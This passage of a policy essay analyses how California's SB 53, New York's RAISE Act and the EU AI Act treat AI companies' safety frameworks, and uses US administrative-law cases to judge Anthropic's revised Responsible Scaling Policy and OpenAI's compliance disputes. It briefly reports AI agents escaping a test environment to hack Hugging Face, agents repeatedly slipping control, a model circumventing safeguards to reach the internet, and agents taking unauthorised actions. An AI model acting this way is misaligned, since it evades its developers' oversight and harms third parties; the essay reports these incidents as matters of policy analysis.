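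Barring companies from ever weakening their promises would give them good reason to promise very little from the start. SB 53 would allow this, because a framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" each subject. xAI's framework, for example, listed procedures the company "may utilize", and wording like that is hard to violate. A ban would also make companies keep safeguards they had learned don't work, wasting effort that could go into better ones.

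Under the statute, a company that no longer wants to keep a strict promise on its website still has to say so publicly and give reasons, or risk a penalty. How much this deters a company from dropping the promise depends on who reads the new text and whether the company cares what they think.

### Which document the law applies to

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under that law and similar ones. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary and sets out what the company thinks good practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from the legal requirements.

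There is a reasonable case for the separation. A voluntary policy that changes every month or so, as the Responsible Scaling Policy did in spring 2026, makes a poor legal standard. A company may also be more willing to try an ambitious commitment if falling short won't lead to a fine. Separation also lets the legal document stay short and fairly stable.

Many of the more interesting promises also fall outside the duty to comply. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval of external reviewers, the sharing of unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and the goals in the Roadmap all come from the voluntary documents. Unless the compliance framework repeats them, Anthropic could break any of these promises without violating the framework that the law enforces.

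But the separation may protect the company less than it seems to. SB 53 also bars developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever they make them. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have followed the Responsible Scaling Policy on a point that mattered to such risks, the attorney general could sue over the claim, though not over the failure to follow the policy. The statute also defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risks, so the attorney general could argue that a voluntary policy fits the definition whatever the company calls it. The company would reply that the law requires one framework and that it has clearly identified which one.

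### New York's law and the federal challenge

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, started out stricter than California's SB 53. The bill that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. California had already moved away from this approach. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the state's law had lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the basis of amendments that brought it close to California's law.

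| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
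| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Regular oversight | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services assesses developers and reports yearly |

The new office could be the most useful difference. In California, nobody has the regular job of comparing each company's conduct with its framework. New York will at least have staff who deal with these companies all year and may notice when a framework changes just before a release. The gap remains, though, because New York has also dropped the ban on dangerous releases that would have applied whatever a company wrote in its framework.

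A federal law could override both statutes, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a proposal to put such an override into the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress passed the bill without the override. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

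By the following spring, the department and Elon Musk's company xAI were both challenging Colorado's AI law, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). Colorado's law mainly addresses discrimination by automated systems and does not require companies to follow their own safety frameworks, so the outcome would not decide whether SB 53 survives. If Congress overrode the state laws without a replacement, the frameworks would again be voluntary promises.

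### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. For models in that category, the framework calls for special safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

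Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said the watchdog had misread the framework, but also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had tried to clarify that it needed the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not think the model had that ability, so it concluded that it had not needed the safeguards.

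The Midas Project questioned both parts of this reply. It argued that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test for this ability and relies on proxies and the judgment of its experts. The watchdog also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the rule was unclear. He wrote that OpenAI seemed to be calling the criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it before the release".

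Whether OpenAI complied depends on what the framework's wording meant before the clarification. If it already meant what OpenAI says, the company complied. If it plainly required safeguards for every high-risk model, OpenAI either broke the framework or changed it, and a material change would have required a new text and a justification within 30 days. If the wording was ambiguous, someone has to decide whose reading counts, and SB 53 does not specify who.

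Courts have met this problem when agencies interpret their own unclear regulations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court said that judges should defer to an agency's reading only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the reading reflects the agency's fair and considered judgment. A reading the agency adopted to defend itself in a lawsuit does not qualify. Under that standard, OpenAI can point out that it published its interpretation before anyone had accused it. But the same document announced results for a model that benefited from the interpretation, so a judge might reasonably want evidence that the company had read the rule that way earlier.

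As far as the public knows, no court has considered the question. The attorney general's office told Fortune it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Only that office can sue for the penalty, so outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI's reading was right, and other companies with similar wording have no ruling to go by.

### Two frameworks and no risk tiers

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document SB 53 requires, in May 2026. In it, the company committed to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The European Union's Code of Practice, a soft-law text for makers of general-purpose models, covers the same four risks.

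In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three more violations. Forlini reported that OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for its major releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no category for loss of control.

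OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This may well be how the company sees the two texts, but it is hard to reconcile with the newer one's wording. If OpenAI did not assign the tiers, it did not do what the framework described. If it assigned them privately, it still had to publish a summary of those assessments and their results when it released each model.

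This complaint looks stronger than the one in February because it does not depend on a disputed phrase. Anyone can check whether OpenAI's reports include the tiers. OpenAI's best answer is probably that its existing assessments cover the same things under other names. That answer would be easier to accept for cybersecurity than for loss of control.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack did not trigger SB 53's duty to report because, according to the state, it did not meet the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, which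 is reportable only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, by covering models still in training or testing and making developers monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request was sensible, but the existing law may have applied to the hack more than the coverage suggested. Its duty to report incidents is narrow, but it also has a broader duty for companies to comply with their own frameworks. These must cover a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI failed to do something its framework promised about this, it could have broken the law even though it had nothing to report.

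California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch, days later. It also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

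The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, OpenAI was slow to hand over the records an attorney general would almost certainly need to show that it had broken its policies.

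The state does not seem to be seeking penalties under SB 53, although a broken internal policy sounds like a case for that law. Lawyers usually cite the laws they are suing under in the caption of a complaint, and this caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a nuisance, but not SB 53. The complaint's opening pages do not mention SB 53 either, and neither does CyberScoop's report on the suit, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

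The state could still rely on SB 53 within its unfair-competition claim without naming it on the first page. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*, and courts allow a plaintiff to use the breach of another statute as the unlawful practice.

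The state had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53 provides for penalties but not an injunction, and the state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The Unfair Competition Law also covers misleading statements of any kind, including blog posts, whereas the duty to comply in SB 53 covers only the framework. The state can argue that OpenAI assured the public of one thing and did another. It does not have to settle which of OpenAI's documents is the framework, or what an ambiguous sentence in it means.

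This makes the case a limited test of SB 53. If California wins, companies will learn that they can be liable under ordinary consumer law for their safety assurances, whether or not those appear in the statutory document. That would matter for voluntary policies like Anthropic's. But a court could decide the case without ruling on what counts as a material modification, or on whether a company may interpret its framework in the same report that announces a release.

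The Unfair Competition Law, unlike SB 53, also lets private plaintiffs sue. A few days before the state sued, four nonprofit groups asked the same San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm from their technology. Private plaintiffs must show that the unfair practice cost them money or property, which the attorney general does not have to do.

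## Giving reasons for a change

SB 53 requires an AI company that makes a material change to its safety framework to publish a justification, but it does not describe what a good one contains. American courts have been working out an answer for federal agencies for about forty years. A court can set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary, and in a series of cases the Supreme Court has established what an agency must explain when it changes its position. No court would apply this test to a company's voluntary policy, but it is a fair way to judge the company's explanation.

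### How the test developed

In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit new cars with airbags or with seatbelts that fasten automatically. It had estimated that such devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under a new president, the department's road safety agency cancelled the order before it took effect. Carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and owners could easily detach most of them, so the agency was no longer sure the order would save many lives.

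The Supreme Court found this explanation inadequate in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags in every car, but it had not discussed doing so. The Court also rejected the carmakers' argument that cancelling a rule should need no more explanation than deciding not to write one. Four justices would have accepted the agency's doubts about the belts. Writing for them, William Rehnquist argued that a change of administration was a reasonable basis for an agency to reassess the costs and benefits of its programmes, though he agreed that it should have considered airbags.

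*State Farm* did not settle whether an agency needs better reasons for changing a policy than for adopting it. The Court answered that question in a dispute over swearing on television. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, had long declined to punish a single passing swear word. It changed that policy in 2004, after the singer Bono swore at the Golden Globe awards, and then found that Fox had broken the indecency rules in two earlier broadcasts.

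In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Court upheld the FCC's new policy by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that an agency must show that it knows it is changing its position and have good reasons for the new policy. It does not have to persuade a court that the new reasons are better than the old ones. But it must give a more detailed explanation if the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the earlier ones, or if people had come to rely seriously on the old policy. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the agency should also have to explain why it had changed, which is harder than showing that the new policy is reasonable. The broadcasters eventually won in 2012, when the Court threw out the findings against them because the FCC had not given them fair notice of the new policy before the broadcasts.

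Since 1978 the Department of Labor had treated service advisers, the car dealership staff who discuss repairs with customers, as exempt from overtime pay. It reversed itself in a 2011 regulation and barely explained why. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Court held that the department owed a fuller explanation because dealers had relied on the old policy for decades when negotiating pay. As a result, judges could not defer to the regulation when they interpreted the statute. Two years later the Court interpreted the statute without deferring to the department and decided that the advisers were exempt.

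*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020) concerned a policy that openly promised very little. Since 2012 the government had given about 700,000 people who came to the country as children protection from deportation and permission to work, for two years at a time. The acting secretary, Elaine Duke, ended the policy in 2017 because the Attorney General thought it unlawful. The Court held, by five votes to four, that she should have considered keeping the protection from deportation without the work permits and other benefits, and the effect on people who had started degrees, careers and families while the policy was in force.

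The government replied that the original memo included a statement that it conferred no rights. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that such a disclaimer might reduce the weight of people's reliance, but that the department had to do the weighing. The Court also refused to consider the fuller reasons that Duke's successor gave nine months later. A department has to defend its decision on the reasons it gave at the time, or make a new decision.

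### The e-cigarette case

A rule-maker can also deny that it changed its position. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did this successfully in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025).

Under a 2009 statute, anyone who wants to sell a new tobacco product must first show the FDA that doing so is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency weighs the chance that the product will help smokers quit against the chance that it will attract people who don't smoke, especially children. In 2016 the FDA extended this requirement to e-cigarettes. Thousands of them were already on sale, so the agency put off enforcement while their makers prepared applications. After a court intervened, the deadline for applications became September 2020.

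Until then, the FDA explained what it wanted through guidance documents, public meetings and a proposed rule. It told companies that it did not generally expect them to run long-term studies and that it might accept other scientific evidence. It advised them to compare their products with others of the same kind. Its January 2020 guidance made flavoured cartridges, which were popular with teenagers, a higher enforcement priority than bottled liquids for refillable devices. The FDA also said that an applicant's plan for keeping its marketing away from children was critical.

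Two small companies, Triton and Vapetasia, applied to sell bottled e-cigarette liquids in dessert, fruit and candy flavours. They relied largely on reviews of published research. The FDA rejected their applications in September 2021 because it wanted strong evidence that their flavours did more to help smokers switch than tobacco-flavoured liquids did. That evidence could come from a randomised trial, a study that followed users over time, or something similarly reliable. To save time, the FDA did not assess the companies' marketing plans.

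The companies lost before a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states, but the full court ruled for them in January 2024 by ten votes to six. Judge Andrew Oldham wrote that the FDA had sent manufacturers on "a wild goose chase". The majority thought the agency had changed its position on the evidence it required, the comparison between flavours and the importance of the type of device, without admitting it. The majority also pointed to an internal FDA memo from July 2021, which told reviewers to treat the lack of a trial or a study over time as a fatal flaw. The FDA replied that it had dropped that approach before it decided these applications.

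The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Samuel Alito compared the FDA's advice to applicants with its later actions on each subject. The agency had told applicants that long-term studies were generally unnecessary, but had never promised that weaker evidence would be enough. It had recommended comparisons between products and repeatedly warned that flavours attracted children, so a request to compare flavours was consistent with its earlier advice. On devices, the Court accepted the agency's explanation that young people moved from one type to another and that flavours appealed to them in every type.

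The FDA asked the Court to decide only whether ignoring the marketing plans was harmless, not whether it was a mistake. The Court held that the Fifth Circuit had used the wrong standard for harmless errors and told it to reconsider.

Alito, writing the Court's opinion, suggested that the FDA had been working out its position as it went along and had been unable or unwilling to tell applicants exactly what they needed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately to defend the agency, which she thought had reasonably left applicants some flexibility. The Court also assumed, without deciding, that the test covers changes from positions in non-binding guidance.

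The decision makes vague advice safer for an agency than precise advice, because outsiders can't prove a change if they can't establish what the old position was. Triton and Vapetasia's reading of the guidance was fairly natural, and they were harmed when it proved wrong. Still, there is a good argument for the result. If courts treated every hint in a guidance document as a position the agency had to defend, agencies would give less advice, and applicants would know even less about what to send in.

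### What Anthropic promised and what replaced it

Anthropic's position was also somewhat unclear when it issued version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on February 24, 2026. The original September 2023 policy matched levels of dangerous ability with the safeguards each would require. The company called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". Its wording on pausing was less direct, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety measures fell behind.

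The promise also had an escape clause. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund traced its wording in a GovAI analysis of version 3.0, which gives their own views. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers seem to have missed it or thought it unimportant.

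In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separated the measures it would take regardless of what its competitors did from those it recommended for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards but changed much of what it had promised for more dangerous models.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied promise to stop if the safeguards were not ready | No such promise |
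| Safeguards for future models | Set for two levels beyond current abilities | Set for the next level only |
| Stopping states from stealing model weights | A commitment for a later level | A recommendation to the industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, the first at the work of an entry-level remote researcher; at that point Anthropic would write a case that it had made the risk acceptable | One threshold, at AI that fits two years of progress into one; the written case becomes a recommendation to the industry |
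| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Included | Left out |

### Applying the agencies' test to version 3.0

Anthropic could first argue, as the FDA did, that it had not changed its position, since the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. Williams and Freund agree that the promise was conditional in principle. But before February, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if a rival was at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Now it starts from the lower level and plans to go higher only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. A court comparing the two texts would almost certainly call that a change.

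Anthropic acknowledged the change, but more plainly in some places than in others. In the introduction to the new policy, it explained why it was giving up the commitment. In its announcement, it described at length how the old approach had fallen short, but never used the word "pause". Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, was blunter in a personal essay, where he called the move away from implied commitments to pause the biggest change in the new version. Under *Regents*, the company could not rely on his essay to fill gaps in its own explanation, but it had already explained this change in the policy's introduction.

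Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which all parties would do better if everyone held back, but any party that holds back alone loses out. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is reasonable, and also convenient for a company that makes money from releasing models. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so Breyer would have wanted to know what had changed.

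Anthropic answered that it had expected its thresholds to mark moments when everyone could see the danger and governments would act, but national policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The thresholds had also proved ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end. This is the best part of the explanation because Anthropic set out what it used to believe and the experience that changed its mind, much as *Fox* requires of an agency with new findings.

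Anthropic's second reason was that crossing a threshold would have brought very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a motive to conclude that it had not crossed one. That is a serious flaw in any rule whose author also does the measuring. The same worry applies to what replaced the promise, because Anthropic still assesses its own models in its Risk Reports, but the pressure is lower now that an unfavourable finding has less severe consequences.

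Anthropic also thought it "overly rigid" to fix safeguards for models several generations away. As an example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which defines five levels of security for model weights and describes the fifth as "currently not possible". That is a good reason not to promise level 5, but a weaker reason not to promise level 4, the standard that Anthropic moved to its recommendations. A court following *State Farm* might ask whether the company had considered keeping level 4 as a firm promise with a later deadline.

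The rule-maker considered one alternative, defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply. It rejected this because loose definitions would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for that, since few outsiders would have noticed.

Two parts of the revision would probably fail the test. One is the removal of radiological and nuclear risks and of references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without making them a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy and had to guess that the company now thought these risks unlikely to be catastrophic. That may be right, but an agency that dropped a category without comment would have to go back and explain why.

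The other is reliance. After the change, critics wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise, and one said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepted that there was probably some truth in such accounts, but was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what to whom. The announcement does not discuss people who had relied on the promise, though Anthropic had reason to think there were some because it recruits on its reputation for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for.

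Anthropic would likely answer much as the government did in *Regents*, saying that anyone could read the escape clause and that it had always intended the policy to be a living document. Roberts's reply also applies here. Those points affect how much weight the reliance deserves, but the company still has to consider it. An employee who took a job because of a promise has also lost much less than someone who faces deportation. A paragraph about the people who relied on the promise, plainly admitting that the company had let them think it was firmer than it was, would probably have been enough.

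### Broken trust and honest revision

When a court finds an agency's explanation inadequate, it usually sends the decision back, and the old rule may stay in force until the agency gives an adequate explanation. Nobody could send back version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, and SB 53 did not change this because Anthropic treats the policy as voluntary. Readers could only decide whether they still trusted the company.

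Some trusted Anthropic less after the change. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, acknowledged that the company had technically reserved the right to make it but still called it "quite the gut punch". He thought Anthropic had given up its experiment in governing itself, though he did not conclude that it had stopped caring about safety. In his view, it would now do whatever it thought right, and outsiders would have to decide how far to trust its judgment.

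Critics also worried that the many companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's could now cite its revision as a reason to weaken their own promises, without adding anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports. Williams and Freund shared this concern and argued that if the problem really was collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation that would bind everyone.

The strongest defence of changing a rule is that an honest revision is better than a promise the company will not keep. Williams and Freund set out three options for a company that could not get its safeguards ready in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little to the danger even when it was adding a lot. Or, as they preferred, it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else in return.

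The two at first had a "rather negative" reaction, mainly because they thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They particularly liked that Anthropic would cover models it used only internally and explain its decisions to go ahead, which no other leading developer did in a structured way. They still thought the company would be "grading its own homework", and suggested firmer commitments it could have made, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it released the most capable models.

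Their change of mind shows that careful readers can reconsider when given a full explanation. But it also depended on their earlier doubt that Anthropic would actually pause, which meant they did not think much was lost when it stopped saying it would. That is a fair defence of the revision, but it does not excuse the company for leaving others with a different impression for more than two years.

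A bad reputation hurts a company that depends on recruits, and Amodei argues that reputation influences the whole industry. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and he finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic could likewise lose candidates over a broken promise. But outsiders cannot tell how many it loses this way, and candidates who read only headlines will judge the reversal without knowing the reasons. Since November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading, investors have also been able to sue over materially misleading statements, but a weak reason given honestly is not misleading.

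### The pause of November 2026

On November 30, nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, so that the company could better protect the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it acts on human intentions and values. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

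Reporters described the pause in different ways. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions the release in its headline and the training delay in its story. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the essay's passage on the delay, which covers only pretraining. The difference matters because a company that delays training can still release models it has already trained, while one that pauses releases can keep training new models and using them internally. Anyone checking in January whether Anthropic kept its word needs to know which of these it promised.

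Anthropic acted at its own discretion. Amodei wrote that it had decided to "require a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", without defining the standard in that passage. The company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Under the old promise, an outsider could at least have asked whether a model had crossed a published threshold and whether the matching safeguards were in place, but this time the only test is whether Anthropic is satisfied. Amodei called the company's steps voluntary and unilateral, and hoped to formalise them over time.

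Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that Anthropic had already paused some training and cybersecurity tests that year after its agents took unauthorised actions. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet.

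These pauses support the defenders' view that a company can act cautiously without a binding promise. They also weaken the main reason Anthropic gave in February, that slowing down alone would harm it too much, because it has since done so. Amodei would probably say that the company can manage a six-week delay but not an open-ended pause. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

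Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, found the delay much less impressive. His group, the AI Futures Project, wants a far longer slowdown. Because research continues while pretraining waits, the median estimate from its model is that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. He was more positive about another of Amodei's steps, a trial rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve the abilities of later models. He estimates that applying this rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would put off full automation of the research by about two weeks. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei was measuring the commercial cost to Anthropic and Lifland the benefit to everyone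 else.

Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 percent higher on the day of the announcement. Whatever caused the rise, the announcement didn't frighten investors. The company's safety critics were less satisfied. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The protesters wanted a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, and the delay does not stop that practice.

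Anthropic will have to decide in January whether to begin training. It explains its decisions to continue development in its Risk Reports, and the next one is due by February. If that report describes the standard Anthropic set in November and the evidence that the company met it, readers will be able to judge whether it had good reason to resume. Outside evaluators have begun working inside the company with access like an employee's, and they could help readers judge this if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

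## Changing a rule just before it applies

Courts that review an agency's reasons rarely ask why it acted on that particular day. A separate body of law covers timing. Under it, courts seldom accept a change to the legal consequences of what people have already done unless the legislature has clearly authorised it. They usually accept a change that only upsets people's plans, because the law could not change without upsetting some.

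### Past consequences and upset plans

In 1981 the US Department of Health and Human Services cut what Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, would repay some hospitals for wages. A court threw the rule out because the department had not given the public notice and a chance to comment. In 1984 the department gave notice, took comments, reissued the rule for the earlier period and made a group of hospitals return more than $2 million. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the hospitals in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), holding that an agency cannot make a retroactive rule unless Congress has expressly given it that power.

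Justice Scalia agreed, using trusts as an example. A rule that taxes what a trust earned last year applies to the past, while a rule that taxes the future income of trusts set up when such income was tax-free only makes the earlier decision to set them up less valuable. Scalia thought an agency could generally make the second kind of rule, but that a court might find it arbitrary if it made a large investment worthless.

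The Court took a similar approach to statutes in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf had shown that a colleague sexually harassed her, but the law at the time did not allow damages. Congress added them while her appeal was pending. The Court refused to apply the new law to her case because it would attach "new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment" and Congress had not clearly asked for that. Justice John Paul Stevens added that a law is not retroactive merely because it upsets people's expectations. For example, a gambling ban hurts someone who has started building a casino, but it applies only to future gambling.

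European Union law also normally prevents a measure from taking effect before its publication. It protects people's plans more than American law does, through the principle of legitimate expectations. In March 1988 the importer Sofrimport shipped apples from Chile. While they were at sea, the European Commission stopped issuing import licences for Chilean apples, although the regulation it was acting under required it to consider goods already in transit. In 1990 the European Court of Justice annulled the measure for those goods and held the Community liable for Sofrimport's losses.

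Such claims rarely succeed. The claimant normally needs a precise assurance from the authority and cannot complain about a change that a prudent trader would have foreseen. This is roughly why the pipe companies lost in *Dansk Rørindustri*.

### Who loses when a rule is loosened

The law on timing developed around people like the hospitals and the apple importer, who suddenly face a new burden. When a rule-maker instead loosens a rule the day before it applies, the people it would have bound have no reason to sue, and those it would have protected cannot call the change retroactive, because it affects only what happens afterwards.

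American courts give outsiders some help against agencies. In 2017, oil and gas companies had until June 3 to carry out their first inspections for methane leaks. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended the requirement for 90 days and published the suspension two days after the deadline. Environmental groups sued, and in *Clean Air Council v. Pruitt* the federal appeals court in Washington held that postponing a rule amounts to amending it, so the agency needed proper authority for the delay.

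Nobody can bring a case like that against a company over its voluntary safety framework. Even a recruit who relied on the framework would probably have a weak claim if the company had always described it as open to revision.

### The AI Act's high-risk duties

The European Union used legislation to loosen a rule shortly before its 2026 deadline. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The main duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for loans, were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. Developers would have had to manage risks, check their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

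In July 2025 dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause, and a Commission spokesman ruled it out. On November 19 the Commission proposed postponing the duties until some months after it had confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, with fixed dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates alone. In May 2026, less than three months before the deadline, their negotiators settled on December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and lending. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, the date moved from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028.

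Anyone could check the Commission's main reason. The European standards bodies were far behind on the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance, and some governments had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the duties. But the Commission also missed its own legal deadline of February 2, 2026, for guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the wider package of changes, which they saw as a retreat from digital rights. The EU's data protection authorities accepted the case for simplification but worried about how the delay would affect people's rights. In a joint opinion in January 2026, they asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. The request was reasonable because not every duty depended on the missing standards.

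The delay may also exempt some systems permanently. Under the Act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the Commission's proposal moved that cut-off along with the deadline. A hiring tool that a private employer starts using in early 2027 would have had to comply under the original date, but under the proposal it may never have to.

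Companies that had paid to comply early lost some of their advantage. They would have had little chance in court, because a spokesman cannot promise what the legislature will do. For about half a year, the law still set the August 2026 date but nearly everyone expected it to move, so companies had to either prepare for a deadline that would probably change or risk being unprepared if it stayed. Rejected applicants who would have benefited from the original date had no legal claim to it, though they were at least represented in the Parliament that agreed to the change.

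### Insiders and the ASL-3 security standard

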